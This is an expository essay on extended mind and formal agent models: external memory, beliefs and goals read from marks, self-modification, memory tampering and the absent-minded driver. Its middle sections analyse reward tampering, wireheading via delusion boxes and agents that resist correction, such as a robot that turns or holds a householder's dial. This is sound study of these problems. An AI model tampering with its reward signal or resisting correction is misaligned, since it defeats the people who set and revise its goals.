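Michaelian thinks the decisive difference between human memory and a notebook is their function. A human memory can change while the brain is storing it and again when the person recalls it, as it mixes with general knowledge and other memories. The brain also uses many of the same systems to imagine future events. He concludes that human memory functions to construct useful representations of possible events, past or future, whereas a notebook functions to preserve entries exactly. A notebook is better than a brain at keeping similar items distinct and storing facts that nobody will need for years,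 but worse at bringing up the few that matter now.

Michaelian points out that this argument leaves the parity principle intact. If part of the brain kept perfect records, we would still call it cognitive, even if we did not call it memory. In *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, Loader (2013) makes a related criticism, that the original example treats Inga's memory as if it were a notebook. He suggests thinking of remembering as a kind of action, so that the question becomes whether Otto remembers when he looks something up, not whether the ink on the page is a memory.

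Defenders of external memory can also reply by citing slime mould. Sims and Kiverstein (2021), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, argue that the mould's use of its trail is extended cognition. They deny that a cognitive agent needs a nervous system, or processes that play the same causal role as a brain. If they are right, the trail can be part of the mould's cognition without resembling human memory. Michaelian could accept this and still refuse to call the trail memory.

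The remaining disagreement is largely about classification. Reid and colleagues define memory as storing and retrieving information about past events, which covers both a slime trail and a notebook. Their definition is useful for comparing how organisms and robots find their way. Michaelian's narrower category is more useful to psychologists explaining why people remember things that never happened.

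### Which design questions depend on the answer

A designer can answer most questions about an external store without deciding whether it is part of the agent's mind. These questions include how many bits the store needs, how long marks last, how often they are wrong, who can change them and whether the agent can learn to use them.

The dispute matters when a question is about the agent itself. Suppose a company has to retest a language-model agent whenever it changes, and the agent rewrites its own notes every day. The company has to test the agent daily if the notes are part of it, but may never have to test it again if they are part of its surroundings. The company can avoid the problem by stating in the rule which files require a new test when they change. The same problem arises in deciding whether two copies of a model with different notes are one agent or two, or whether an agent still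 believes something in its notes between sessions.

A moral question is harder to avoid by choosing a definition of "mind". Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, destroying it is more like injuring him than damaging his property. But someone who thinks the notebook is only a tool can also consider destroying it a grave harm, because Otto cannot manage without it. The extended mind thesis may change why the notebook should be protected more than how much it should be protected.

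The four conditions would also make poor design goals. The trust condition requires the agent to accept its notes automatically, but notes go out of date and other people can alter them, so a designer usually wants the agent to check them. More careful checking makes the agent's notes less like Otto's. The past endorsement condition is a poor guide to security. If a stranger changes "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook, the condition implies that the new entry is not one of his beliefs, but he will still walk to the wrong street. A designer therefore has to protect every entry that can guide the agent, whether or not it counts as a belief.

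## Beliefs and goals read from the surroundings

Anyone who changes an address in Otto's notebook changes where he walks, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind. A written mark outside the agent can affect a choice by changing what the agent expects to happen or what it is trying to achieve. Decision theory represents these separately, using a probability for each outcome and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.

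### A choice rule with a mark in it

Let s be the internal state with which an agent arrives at a choice, and m the mark it then observes. The agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(y | s, m, a) · U(y; s, m)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. If m makes a difference to P, the agent reads a belief from its surroundings. If m makes a difference to U, it reads a goal from them. Either way, two agents with the same s can choose differently.

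Suppose a delivery robot has no internal clock and relies on a wall clock for the time. It wants to get into a building quickly. The front door takes 2 minutes if it is open and 12 if it is locked, because the robot must then go to the side door. Going straight to the side door takes 5 minutes. If the clock shows five o'clock, the front door is open with probability 0.95, so trying it takes 2.5 minutes on average. If the clock shows seven, the probability is 0.05 and the average is 11.5 minutes. The robot therefore goes to the front door at five and the side door at seven, with the same internal state and the same goal. A stopped clock would give it a false belief without changing its goal.

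Once inside, the robot reads the label on its parcel. Its program assigns a utility of 1 if the parcel ends up in the room on the label and 0 otherwise. The robot goes to Room 12 if the label is "Room 12" and to Room 40 if it is "Room 40", even though its inner state before reading the label is the same in both cases. Instructions in a language-model agent's files can supply a goal in the same way. Adam and his Twin Earth duplicate also had different desires in the same inner state, but they moved alike, whereas the robot goes to different rooms depending on the label.

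Some marks change both a robot's beliefs and its goals. For example, a card on a door that reads "Back Monday, leave parcels in Room 14" changes what the robot expects to find behind the door and where it should take a parcel.

### Evidence about a goal, or the goal itself

Suppose a clerk sticks the Room 40 label on a parcel that the sender meant for Room 12, and the robot takes it to Room 40. Whether the robot got what it wanted depends on what role the label plays in its goal.

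The label may be evidence. The robot then has a fixed goal, to get the parcel to whichever room the sender intended. Call that room g. The robot doesn't know g, so it averages over the possibilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(g | m) · EU(a | g)

where EU(a | g) is the expected utility of a if the intended room is g. On this reading the robot had a false belief about g, and it failed.

Alternatively, the label may set the goal. The robot then wants the parcel to go to whatever room is on the label, and its expected utility is EU(a | m), with that room in place of g. On this reading, the robot succeeded and only the clerk made a mistake.

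If the robot is certain that the label is right, P(g | m) is 1 for the room on the label and 0 for every other room. The first formula then reduces to the second, so the two robots assign the same value to each action and behave identically. They also behave identically if labels are occasionally wrong but the robot has no other clue, since the room on the label is still the best guess.

A second clue can distinguish a robot that treats the label as evidence of what the sender meant from one that takes its goal from the label. Suppose the label reads "40" and the packing slip reads "12". The robot knows that the parcel is equally likely to be for either room, and that labels are wrong once in 100 parcels and slips once in 1,000, independently. The probability that the sender meant Room 12 is then about 91%, so the first robot goes to Room 12, while the second still goes to Room 40.

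### Turning the dial

So far the robot could read the mark but not alter it. Now suppose a robot controls a room's temperature, and the householder orders it to match the room to a dial. The dial reads 20 degrees and the room is at 17. Heating the room to 20 lowers the robot's utility by 3, turning the dial down to 17 lowers it by 1, and getting what it wants raises it by 10.

| Action | Room afterwards | Dial afterwards | Score if it wants the room to match whatever the dial then reads | Score if it wants the temperature the dial showed when the order was given |
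|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 17 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat the room | 20 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Turn the dial | 17 | 17 | 9 | −1 |

A robot that wants the room's temperature to match the dial's later reading turns the dial, while one that wants the temperature the dial showed at the time of the order heats the room. The two robots have the same beliefs about heaters and dials. Both would heat the room if the dial were out of reach or if turning it carried a penalty above 3, so an onlooker who saw a robot heating a room could not tell which goal it had.

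A robot that treats the dial as evidence of what the householder wants also heats the room. If it turned the dial itself, it would know why the reading had changed, so the new reading would not be evidence of what she wants. A robot therefore has a reason to tamper with a mark when the mark's reading after the robot acts determines its goal, and not merely because the mark sets its goal.

The robots that heat the room act differently if the householder later turns the dial up to 22. The one with the order-time goal keeps the room at 20 degrees. The one that treats the dial as evidence learns that she now wants the room warmer, and heats it further. The robot that wants the room to match the later reading has a reason to stop her. If holding the dial still takes 1 unit of effort and heating the room from 20 to 22 takes 2, it holds the dial.

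*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this reasoning with causal diagrams. If something affects an agent's score only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. So the robot that treats the dial as evidence may have a reason to wipe dust off the dial, but not to turn it. This guarantee no longer holds if the dial affects the score directly. Even then, the diagrams don't prove that the agent has a reason to tamper, because they can only rule one out.

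Treating a mark as evidence is safe only if the agent learns from it in the right way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses agents that learn what to aim for while they are already acting on it. Such an agent may push its learning in a convenient direction even when doing so earns it less reward, whatever the correct reward function is. For example, turning the dial carries a penalty of 1 and leaves the room at 17, so the robot ends up exactly 1 worse off than if it had done nothing, whatever fixed temperature the householder wants.

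The paper formalises two safeguards. Roughly, a learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot shift which goal it should expect to learn, and uninfluenceable if it only discovers a fact that those actions do not affect. An agent can sometimes invert a process that is merely unriggable. Suppose the householder is equally likely to want 17 or 20, and the robot rewires the dial to swap its two readings. Each reading is as likely as before, but the dial now always shows the number the householder does not want.

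An uninfluenceable process prevents this, but the designer has to specify much more in advance. For example, if an agent is to learn its goal by asking a parent, the designer has to define "asking" and "parent". The evidence reading therefore still needs an account of how a machine's symbols come to stand for anything.

### Agents that can change their own utility function

The householder's dial was outside the robot. A program's utility function is usually in its own memory, but an agent that can write to that memory is in a position similar to the robot's.

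Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model this by letting each action include a choice of utility function for the next step. Let uₖ be the agent's utility function at step k, with values between 0 and 1, and let hₖ be the history through that step, including its action and the observation that follows. From step t onwards, the agent could maximise the expected value of either of these sums:

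later utility functions: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ)

present utility function: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ)

An agent that maximises the first sum does best by switching to a function that gives every history a utility of 1, which is the same mistake as turning the dial. The sum then reaches its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.9. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1", so it optimises its utility perfectly and no longer needs to win at chess.

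An agent avoids this if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees what a change to itself would do. If the chess program predicts that its altered self would play badly, it judges the change to be bad. If it wrongly assumes that it would play as before, it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent meeting both conditions makes only harmless changes to itself, meaning that every policy it adopts still chooses the best actions by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had reached a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains from the change.

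The theorem also assumes that changes to the agent's code do not affect what it observes. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, show why this matters. Their agents also judge the future by their present utility functions, but the environment can read their code and respond to it. In the "Simpleton Gambit", a trusted scientist offers an agent permanent bliss if it becomes as intelligent as a stone. Let p be the probability that the offer is genuine and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent would otherwise receive. By their calculation, an agent that wants reward accepts once

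p > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the agent accepts if it is more than two-thirds sure of the offer. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that knowledge-seeking agents and agents with certain goals would also change themselves under suitable pressure, but that an agent that wanted only to keep its code unchanged would not. The agents that accept still follow their present utility functions, because in these environments damaging themselves is the best way to get what they already want. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), a later paper by Orseau and Ring, also lets the environment modify an agent's memory.

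Whether the theorem rules out an agent turning the dial depends on whether the modeller treats the dial as part of the utility function or part of the environment. If the dial's position is part of the utility function, turning it to 17 replaces "wants 20 degrees" with "wants 17 degrees", so an agent that judges the future by its present function heats the room instead. If the utility function is "the room matches the dial" and the dial is part of the environment, the same agent turns the dial. This leaves its utility function unchanged and is consistent with the theorem. Everitt and colleagues note a similar gap in the chess example, since their result does not stop the program from tampering with the chessboard software to receive a high reward without winning.

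The theorem also has a drawback for designers, because an agent that protects its present goal will resist correction if they specified that goal badly. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. The robot that keeps to 20 degrees after the householder asks for 22 has a mild form of this problem.

### What a utility function can be about

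Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, classify agents by what their utility functions assign value to. They distinguish environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. A heating robot of each type would count something different as success:

| What has utility | Xu and Hubinger's example | What a heating robot would want | A cheap way to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
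| Environmental states | an agent that maximises paperclips | the room at 20 degrees | heat the room |
| Observations | an agent that wants perfect virtual reality | a thermometer reading of 20 | hold a warm cup against the thermometer |
| Internal states | an agent that cares only about inner peace | a record in its memory that the room is at 20 | write the record |
| Actions | an agent that just wants to twitch | to press the heater's switch | press it, even if the heater is broken |

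In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied a general form of the thermometer shortcut. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent could program to show it anything. They argue that an agent seeking reward would set the box to report the maximum reward forever. Agents seeking a goal that they recognised from their observations, or trying to predict those observations, would use the box too. An agent seeking knowledge would not keep using it, because it would learn nothing about the world from signals it had written itself.

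Defining utility over environmental states rules out the thermometer trick but not the dial trick, because the dial is part of the environment and a robot that turns it really does make the room and the dial match. The four types therefore do not distinguish the robot that turns the dial from the one that heats the room.

Xu and Hubinger's idea of a conditional utility function comes closer. This function takes an input, such as an observation, and returns an ordinary utility function. In their example, an agent watches a human, infers what the human wants and then pursues it. The delivery robot's program could be conditional in this sense, because it takes a label and returns a utility function over places where the parcel might end up.

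Because behaviour alone does not determine what a system wants, it often does not determine the type of goal either. The room temperature, a thermostat's sensor reading and its internal state normally change together, so the thermostat's goal could be about any of them. Xu and Hubinger therefore use their scheme to describe how an agent represents its situation, which an observer may be able to discover only by looking inside the agent.

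### A single utility function for every case

A critic could object that none of this requires goals that vary with the surroundings. Let W(y, m) be the utility of outcome y when the mark is m. The delivery robot then has one permanent goal, to take each parcel to the address on its label, and it merely learns from a new label which room that is. Any agent can be redescribed this way, because a rule that maps m to a utility function over y contains the same information as a single function of m and y. Xu and Hubinger acknowledge this equivalence and say they are still confused about its implications.

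The objection is mathematically correct, and the single function is often the better description. It explains what two robots with different labels have in common, and why nobody has to reprogram a robot for each new parcel. But it hides the difference between satisfying a goal and replacing it. In W(room, dial), heating the room and turning the dial are two ways to get a match, which is right for the robot that turns the dial. For the other robot, W has to refer to the dial's reading at the time of the order, which no later action can change.

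The single function can also hide mistakes. If the robot's permanent goal is to follow labels, delivering a mislabelled parcel to the wrong room counts as a success. It counts as a failure only if W refers to the room the sender intended, and then the label is again only evidence of which room that is.

The single function must also specify how good each dial reading is, apart from whether the room matches it. A set of separate goals leaves this open. Suppose we take the robot that wants a match with the later reading and add a constant b(m) to its utility for each dial reading m. With the dial fixed, every action gets the same constant, so the robot's choices stay the same. Once it can reach the dial, heating scores 7 + b(20) and turning the dial scores 9 + b(17). If b(20) exceeds b(17) by more than 2, the robot now heats the room. An order to match the dial does not determine the difference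 between these constants, and we could not learn it by watching the robot while the dial is out of reach.

A designer might try to prevent tampering by making b(17) very low, but the robot would then also have a reason to stop the householder from turning the dial to 17 herself. Xu and Hubinger tentatively suggest instead making the agent treat the condition its goal depends on as certain to occur. A robot built this way would take the reading of 20 as given and heat the room. It would need another rule for when to reread the dial, and until that rule applied it would ignore a householder who had changed her mind.

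## Modelling the agent as a function of its history

The implications of a theorem about self-modification depended on whether the householder's dial counted as part of the robot or part of its surroundings. The corridor robot's peg raises a similar question about memory, because the peg is external memory if it counts as part of the surroundings and internal state if it counts as part of the robot.

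### Moving the boundary around a mark

Let oₜ be everything the robot observes at step t apart from the mark, aₜ everything it does apart from writing, and mₜ the state of the mark. The rule π(a, m′ | o, m) gives the probability that the robot does a and leaves the mark in state m′, when it observes o and finds the mark in state m. The probability of a whole run, including the marks, is the product over all steps of

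P(oₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ, mₜ₊₁ | oₜ, mₜ)

The world supplies the P factor and the robot supplies the π factor. If the peg is outside the boundary, mₜ is part of the robot's observation and mₜ₊₁ is part of its action. If the peg is inside, both are internal states. The product is the same in either case, and so is its sum over all the runs that differ only in their marks. Every sequence of lamps, cells and turns therefore has the same probability in both models.

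The formula assumes that only the robot writes the mark and that the rest of the world does not respond to it, since P does not include m. If either assumption fails, the modeller cannot simply move the peg inside the robot's boundary, because only observations and actions may cross it. A cleaner who lowers the peg would change the robot's internal state without giving it an observation. A guard who sees the raised peg and locks the left arm would be responding to something other than the robot's actions. To include them, the modeller would have to count the cleaner's push as an observation and the peg's visible position as an action.

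A modeller can treat random disturbances as noise in the robot's internal state if they are independent of everything else. For example, gusts of wind that flip the peg in 10% of runs can be treated this way if they affect nothing else. But if the same gusts also blow a door shut at the junction, whether the peg flips is correlated with whether the door is shut, so the noise is no longer purely internal.

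A policy depends on history if two histories ending in the same observation can lead to different probabilities for the next action. With the peg outside the boundary, the robot turns left after every history that ends in "junction, peg up", so its policy doesn't depend on history. With the peg inside, the observation is just "junction", and the probability of a left turn is 1 after a red lamp and 0 after a green one. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on its history under the second boundary but not the first, although changing the lamp changes the turn in both models.

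The blog post *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* likewise describes how, for a memoryless agent, all the information that connects past and future flows through the world outside it. Its example is a keyboard, which passes on vast amounts of text over the years but keeps almost none of it.

### Private notes and a complete record

An agent with a complete record of its past would not need the peg, because the record already contains the lamp's colour. In *Private memory confers no advantage*, Alexander proves a general result of this kind for agents that remember every observation and action. Some of these agents can also write themselves notes that the environment cannot see, and both their actions and their notes may be random. He proves that every agent with private notes has an equivalent agent without them, meaning that in every environment, each finite sequence of observations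 and actions has the same probability for both agents.

This is easy to see if the agent writes its notes by a fixed rule, since the replacement can reconstruct them from the record. The harder case is an agent that tosses a coin and writes down the result. Alexander's replacement then chooses its actions with the probabilities

π′(a | h) = P(h, a) / P(h)

P(h) is the probability that the original agent takes all the actions in history h when the environment supplies the observations in h. P(h, a) is the probability that it takes all those actions and then action a. If P(h) is zero, the replacement can do anything after h, because h never occurs.

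The proof builds up a history one item at a time. Suppose the history so far has the same probability for both agents. Adding an observation keeps the probabilities equal, because the environment's response depends on the history and not on the notes. Adding an action a also keeps them equal, because the replacement takes the actions so far with probability P(h) and then takes a with probability P(h, a)/P(h), and the product of these is P(h, a).

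For example, suppose a robot tosses a coin, privately writes "left" or "right", and at each later fork goes the way it wrote with probability 0.9. Its replacement goes left at the first fork half the time. If it went left there, it goes left at the next fork with probability

(½ · 0.9² + ½ · 0.1²) / ½ = 0.82

After two left turns the probability rises to 0.89. The replacement uses its own past turns as evidence of what the note would have contained, so it needs a record of its actions as well as its observations. Alexander points out that only agents that never randomise can leave their actions out of the record.

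The replacement may need far more computation than the original agent. In general, it has to consider every sequence of notes the original might have written, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the history. With two possible notes at each step, there are about a million sequences after 20 steps and a trillion after 40. If there are infinitely many possible notes, the replacement has to sum infinite series. It needs much less computation if the original reads only its latest note, because the replacement can then keep a running probability for each possible note, although these probabilities are themselves a kind of private memory.

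The peg can still be useful, because the theorem compares private notes with a complete record that grows at every step, and the corridor robot has no such record. Alexander also accepts that private memory may make an agent easier to build.

His proof excludes environments that can simulate the agent, because such an environment can reward equivalent agents differently. Suppose one robot privately tosses a coin and notes the result while it waits for a step, then turns left or right according to the note. An equivalent robot waits for a step and tosses the coin only as it turns. Each turns left half the time. Now suppose the environment copies each robot just after the wait and runs the copy alongside the original. The first robot and its copy always turn the same way, while the second robot and its copy agree only half the time. An environment that rewards agreement would therefore reward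 the first robot more on average.

### When the world can read or rewrite the store

Alexander's scratch paper is private, but the corridor robot's peg is in plain view. Suppose the robot chooses its turn at random and a guard at the junction wants to block it. If the robot tosses a coin at the lamp and records the result with the peg, the guard can read the peg and block the robot every time. If the robot tosses the coin at the junction instead, the guard has to guess, and the robot gets past half the time. Alexander's proof does not cover this case, because the guard's response depends on what the robot has recorded.

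In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider an environment that can also rewrite the agent's memory. At each step, the environment gives the agent an entire memory, which is supposed to contain the agent's history. They call the memory true if it has grown by exactly one action and observation at each step without changing what was there before, and counterfeit otherwise.

An agent that has unlimited computing power, never randomises and trusts its memory can sometimes detect tampering, because its memory may contain an action that it would never have taken. But a memory without such an action may still have been altered. The environment can let the agent act for N steps, delete the last N/2 of them, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. Every action left in the memory is one the agent would have taken, so the agent doesn't notice that it keeps losing half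 of its recent past.

A reliable clock would reveal that steps were missing. Orseau and Ring argue, without complete proofs, that an environment could still deceive some agents indefinitely. An agent that seeks reward or accurate predictions may settle into predictable behaviour, and an environment that can predict its actions can write a false history containing exactly those actions. An agent that seeks knowledge remains unpredictable, so they think an environment could make only finitely many changes without the agent detecting them. They have not ruled out an environment that disguises the existing history instead of inventing a new one. Encrypting the memory would help, at best, only in environments that let the agent write to it.

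Random behaviour can also get more reward than deterministic behaviour when the environment controls the agent's memory. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the environment gives the agent the same memory after each of its first two actions. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent acts differently from how it did at step 2, and otherwise restores that memory. An agent that never randomises always acts the same way given the same memory, so it never gets the reward. An agent that chooses between two actions at random gets it half the time. With |A| actions, the paper gives the average reward as 1/|A|, but the environment it describes would yield 1 − 1/|A|. The two figures agree when there are two actions, and random behaviour does better under either.

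An agent whose memory may be false needs a different kind of policy. The usual form, π(a | h), assumes that h is what really happened. The alternative is π(a | m), where m is whatever the memory now contains. The agent can then treat m as evidence about its past without trusting it, and it may not even know how many steps have gone by. To work out which environment it is in, it has to consider how readily each one would produce m. For an agent that only watches, Orseau and Ring give each environment q the weight

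w_q · (Σ γₜ) / Γ

where w_q is the probability of q before the agent looks at its memory, and the sum runs over the steps t at which q would produce m. The discount γₜ counts earlier steps more heavily, and Γ is the sum of all the discounts.

Suppose the corridor robot finds a note that the lamp was red. It thinks there is a 90% chance that its notes are honest and a 10% chance that a prankster writes "red" on every journey. If we ignore the discount, the honest case has a weight of 0.9 · ½ = 0.45 and the prankster case has a weight of 0.1 · 1 = 0.1. The probability that the note is honest is therefore 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. The probability that the lamp was red is higher, about 91%, because the lamp is red half the time even if a prankster writes the notes. The robot should still turn left, though it is now less sure that its notes are honest.

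In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) extend the idea from the memory to the whole agent. A modeller can still draw a boundary around the agent, but the environment computes and can modify everything inside it.

### Beliefs and goals that fit a policy

A policy describes what an agent does after each history, but not what the agent believes or wants. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* which beliefs and goals are consistent with a given policy. They draw on Dennett's idea of treating a system as an agent when that is useful, and give the proofs in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

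An interpretation of a system consists of an imagined environment and a goal. At any step the environment may produce a success, which the system does not observe, and the goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy is optimal for that environment and goal. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes" and can be quite different from its real surroundings.

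A policy usually has many permissible interpretations. For example, the corridor robot's turns are optimal if a red lamp means that left is correct and the robot wants to reach the correct arm. The same turns are also optimal if red means that right is correct and the robot wants to reach the wrong arm.

The interpretation can change as the agent gains experience. After a history h, the rest of the agent's behaviour is itself a policy,

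πₕ(a | h′) = π(a | h followed by h′)

McGregor and colleagues prove that if π is optimal for some interpretation, then πₕ is optimal for an updated version of it. The update applies Bayes' rule to the observations and actions in h, under the assumption that no success has occurred so far, even if one has.

Their example illustrates the extra assumption. An agent's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9, which puts it in situation X, where action A would bring a second success. If the first step fails, the agent is in situation Y, where only action B brings success. The agent cannot tell X from Y. Although ordinary updating makes X nine times as likely as Y, the agent should choose B, because in X it has already achieved its goal and its choice matters only in Y. Planning to choose B guarantees at least one success, compared with a 90% chance if it plans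 to choose A.

An interpreter can avoid this unusual update by choosing a different environment. McGregor and colleagues take the original environment and remove every success after the first. This doesn't change the chance of at least one success, so the same policies remain optimal, and ordinary Bayesian updating now gives a permissible interpretation at every step.

The proof of the update theorem is by contradiction. Suppose that after history h some other continuation did better than πₕ. The agent could then follow π, switch to the better continuation if h occurred, and do better overall, so π would not have been optimal. This argument requires the combined policy to be available to the agent. It always is when any policy is allowed, but a limit on memory may rule it out. McGregor and colleagues call a set of policies "closed under trajectory splicing" if it contains all such combinations,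 and prove the update theorem for every such set.

They also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some environment and goal exactly when it never randomises. To show that this holds for every policy that never randomises, they imagine an environment that produces a success with probability ¾ at each step until the agent departs from the policy, after which no further success can occur. An agent following the policy is certain to succeed eventually, and any other agent has some chance of failing. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, at least one of which must do as well as the mixture. The mixture therefore cannot be the only optimum.

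As a result, behaviour alone cannot distinguish agents from things that are not agents. A welded robot arm that never moves is the unique best solution in a world where any movement would ruin its chances of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such interpretations are very useful, and acknowledge that their framework cannot yet be used to judge which interpretations are better than others. An observer can use the framework to show that a set of beliefs and goals is consistent with what the robot does, but not that the robot is pursuing those goals in any more interesting sense.

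McGregor and colleagues' definitions imply that moving the boundary affects which beliefs are permissible, although they do not discuss moving it. Suppose two corridor robots are halfway to the junction, one after a red lamp and one after a green. If the pegs are outside the boundary, the robots have the same remaining policy, which is to turn left if the peg is up and right if it is down, so every interpretation permissible for one is permissible for the other. If the pegs are inside, one robot will turn left and the other right, and an interpretation in which only the left arm brings success fits only the robot that will turn left. So on this account, the two robots differ in what they believe about the lamp only if the modeller counts the pegs as part of them.

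### Beliefs read from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign each internal state m of a machine a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined world. When a new observation moves the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) must be the result of updating ψ(m) on that observation by Bayes' rule. The machine's action in each state must also maximise expected future reward under the belief assigned to that state.

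In the worked example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden state has the value 1. The machine takes one action when the number is below about 0.119 and another when it is higher. Under this interpretation the machine is pursuing rewards, but it never observes them.

Biehl and Virgo ask whether a machine's beliefs are consistent, and these beliefs can be wrong about the real world. In situated-automata theory, the information a state carries depends on what the real world is like and cannot be false.

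The two ways of interpreting a machine give different results for the corridor robot with one bit of internal state. Biehl and Virgo's machines act on their internal state alone, so the robot's latest observation has to count as part of that state. Its internal state is then the same in the third cell as in the seventh. But if the corridor always has ten cells, a robot that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule would keep track of its cell, so its beliefs in those two cells would have to differ. Under their definition, the robot therefore cannot have consistent beliefs about a corridor of exactly ten cells, though it can about an imagined corridor in which every cell is equally likely to be the last. McGregor and colleagues would permit either interpretation, because a robot that counted cells would behave in the same way.

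Looking inside the machine thus rules out some beliefs that are consistent with its behaviour. But to do this, an observer needs to know how the machine works. Biehl and Virgo's definition also excludes any machine that follows Bayes' rule only approximately.

### The absent-minded driver

The consistent-update theorem can fail for an agent with limited memory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a well-known example. To get home, a driver has to leave a motorway at the second of two exits. Getting home is worth 4 to him, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

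Because he observes the same thing at both exits, he must continue with the same probability p at each. His expected payoff is

(1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p = 2/3, which gives him 4/3. If he always continues, he gets 1, and if he always takes the first exit he reaches, he gets 0.

Piccione and Rubinstein found that a driver who does not randomise will want to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected. Before he sets off, his best plan is to continue at both exits, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. But if he then reasons that he would also have left at an earlier exit, he must conclude that this is the first one and that he should continue after all.

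Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when driving, but that there is no inconsistency. The best random plan supports them. With p = 2/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second in two-thirds of his journeys. When he is at an exit, it is therefore the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he considers continuing with some other probability q at this exit, while keeping to his plan at the other. Continuing at the first exit is worth 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4 = 2, so his expected payoff is

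3/5 · 2q + 2/5 · [q + 4(1 − q)] = 8/5

The result doesn't depend on q, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. He would have one only if he assumed that changing his mind here also changed what he did at the other exit, in which case q = 1/3 would look best. The conflict therefore comes from what he thinks he is choosing. In a later response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explain that they originally aimed to show that the usual model of such decisions has serious problems.

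McGregor and colleagues use a simpler version with infinitely many identical exits, in which the driver succeeds only if he leaves at the second. If he leaves at each exit with probability p, his chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The only best memoryless policy is therefore random. A random policy could not be the only best one if every policy were available to him.

The original payoffs fit their framework too, if we divide them by 4 and treat them as chances of success. The best memoryless policy, p = 2/3, then succeeds with probability 1/3. Suppose the driver has continued past the first exit. Updating on this gives an imagined world in which he is at the second exit, and a driver who continues with probability q now succeeds with probability

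q · ¼ + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − ¾q

At q = 2/3 this is only ½, while a memoryless driver with q = 0.1 would succeed with probability 0.925. That driver belongs in the comparison because he too could have continued past the first exit, although he rarely would have. The original policy is therefore no longer the best memoryless one. The proof of the update theorem would replace it with a policy that continues with probability 2/3 at the first exit and always leaves at the second, but a driver who cannot tell the exits apart cannot follow it.

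### A driver who leaves a mark

The following calculations extend McGregor and colleagues' example by letting the driver mark the road. Their memoryless driver could not use a mark, because in their formalism an agent with a single internal state ignores even its latest observation. The calculations therefore also let him respond to what he currently sees, as memoryless policies elsewhere in reinforcement learning do.

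Suppose he can tie a ribbon to a post at the first exit, and the ribbon is visible from the second. If he sees no ribbon, he ties one and drives on. If he sees a ribbon, he takes the exit. He now gets home every time and earns 4, instead of the 4/3 he could expect without the ribbon. A modeller who draws the boundary around both the driver and the ribbon would say that he remembers whether he has passed an exit.

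His policy also remains optimal after an update. Once he has continued and seen the ribbon, he should leave in the updated world, and he does. No driver could earn more than 4, even with a perfect memory, so his policy is optimal among all policies. The theorem always holds for the set of all policies, so the continuation of his policy is at least as good as any other, including every memoryless one.

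The ribbon does not make the theorem true of memoryless policies in general. To show this, suppose that home is at the third exit and only leaving there counts as a success. Without a mark, the driver's chance of success is p²(1 − p), which is at most 4/27, or about 15%. Now give him a flag on the car that he can raise or lower at any exit, and that starts down. When it is down, he drives on and raises it with probability b. When it is up, he leaves with probability x and otherwise drives on with it still up. He can reach home by raising the flag at either the first or the second exit, so his chance of success is

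b(1 − x)x + (1 − b)bx = bx(2 − b − x)

This is highest when b and x are both 2/3, which gives 8/27, or about 30%. No other way of using the flag does better.

The flag doubles his chance of getting home, but his policy fails the update test again. At the third exit he should always leave, but he leaves only two-thirds of the time if the flag is up and never if it is down. With one flag he can distinguish only two situations, and there are three exits. With two flags he can use a different arrangement at each exit. He then gets home every time, and his policy stays optimal after each update.
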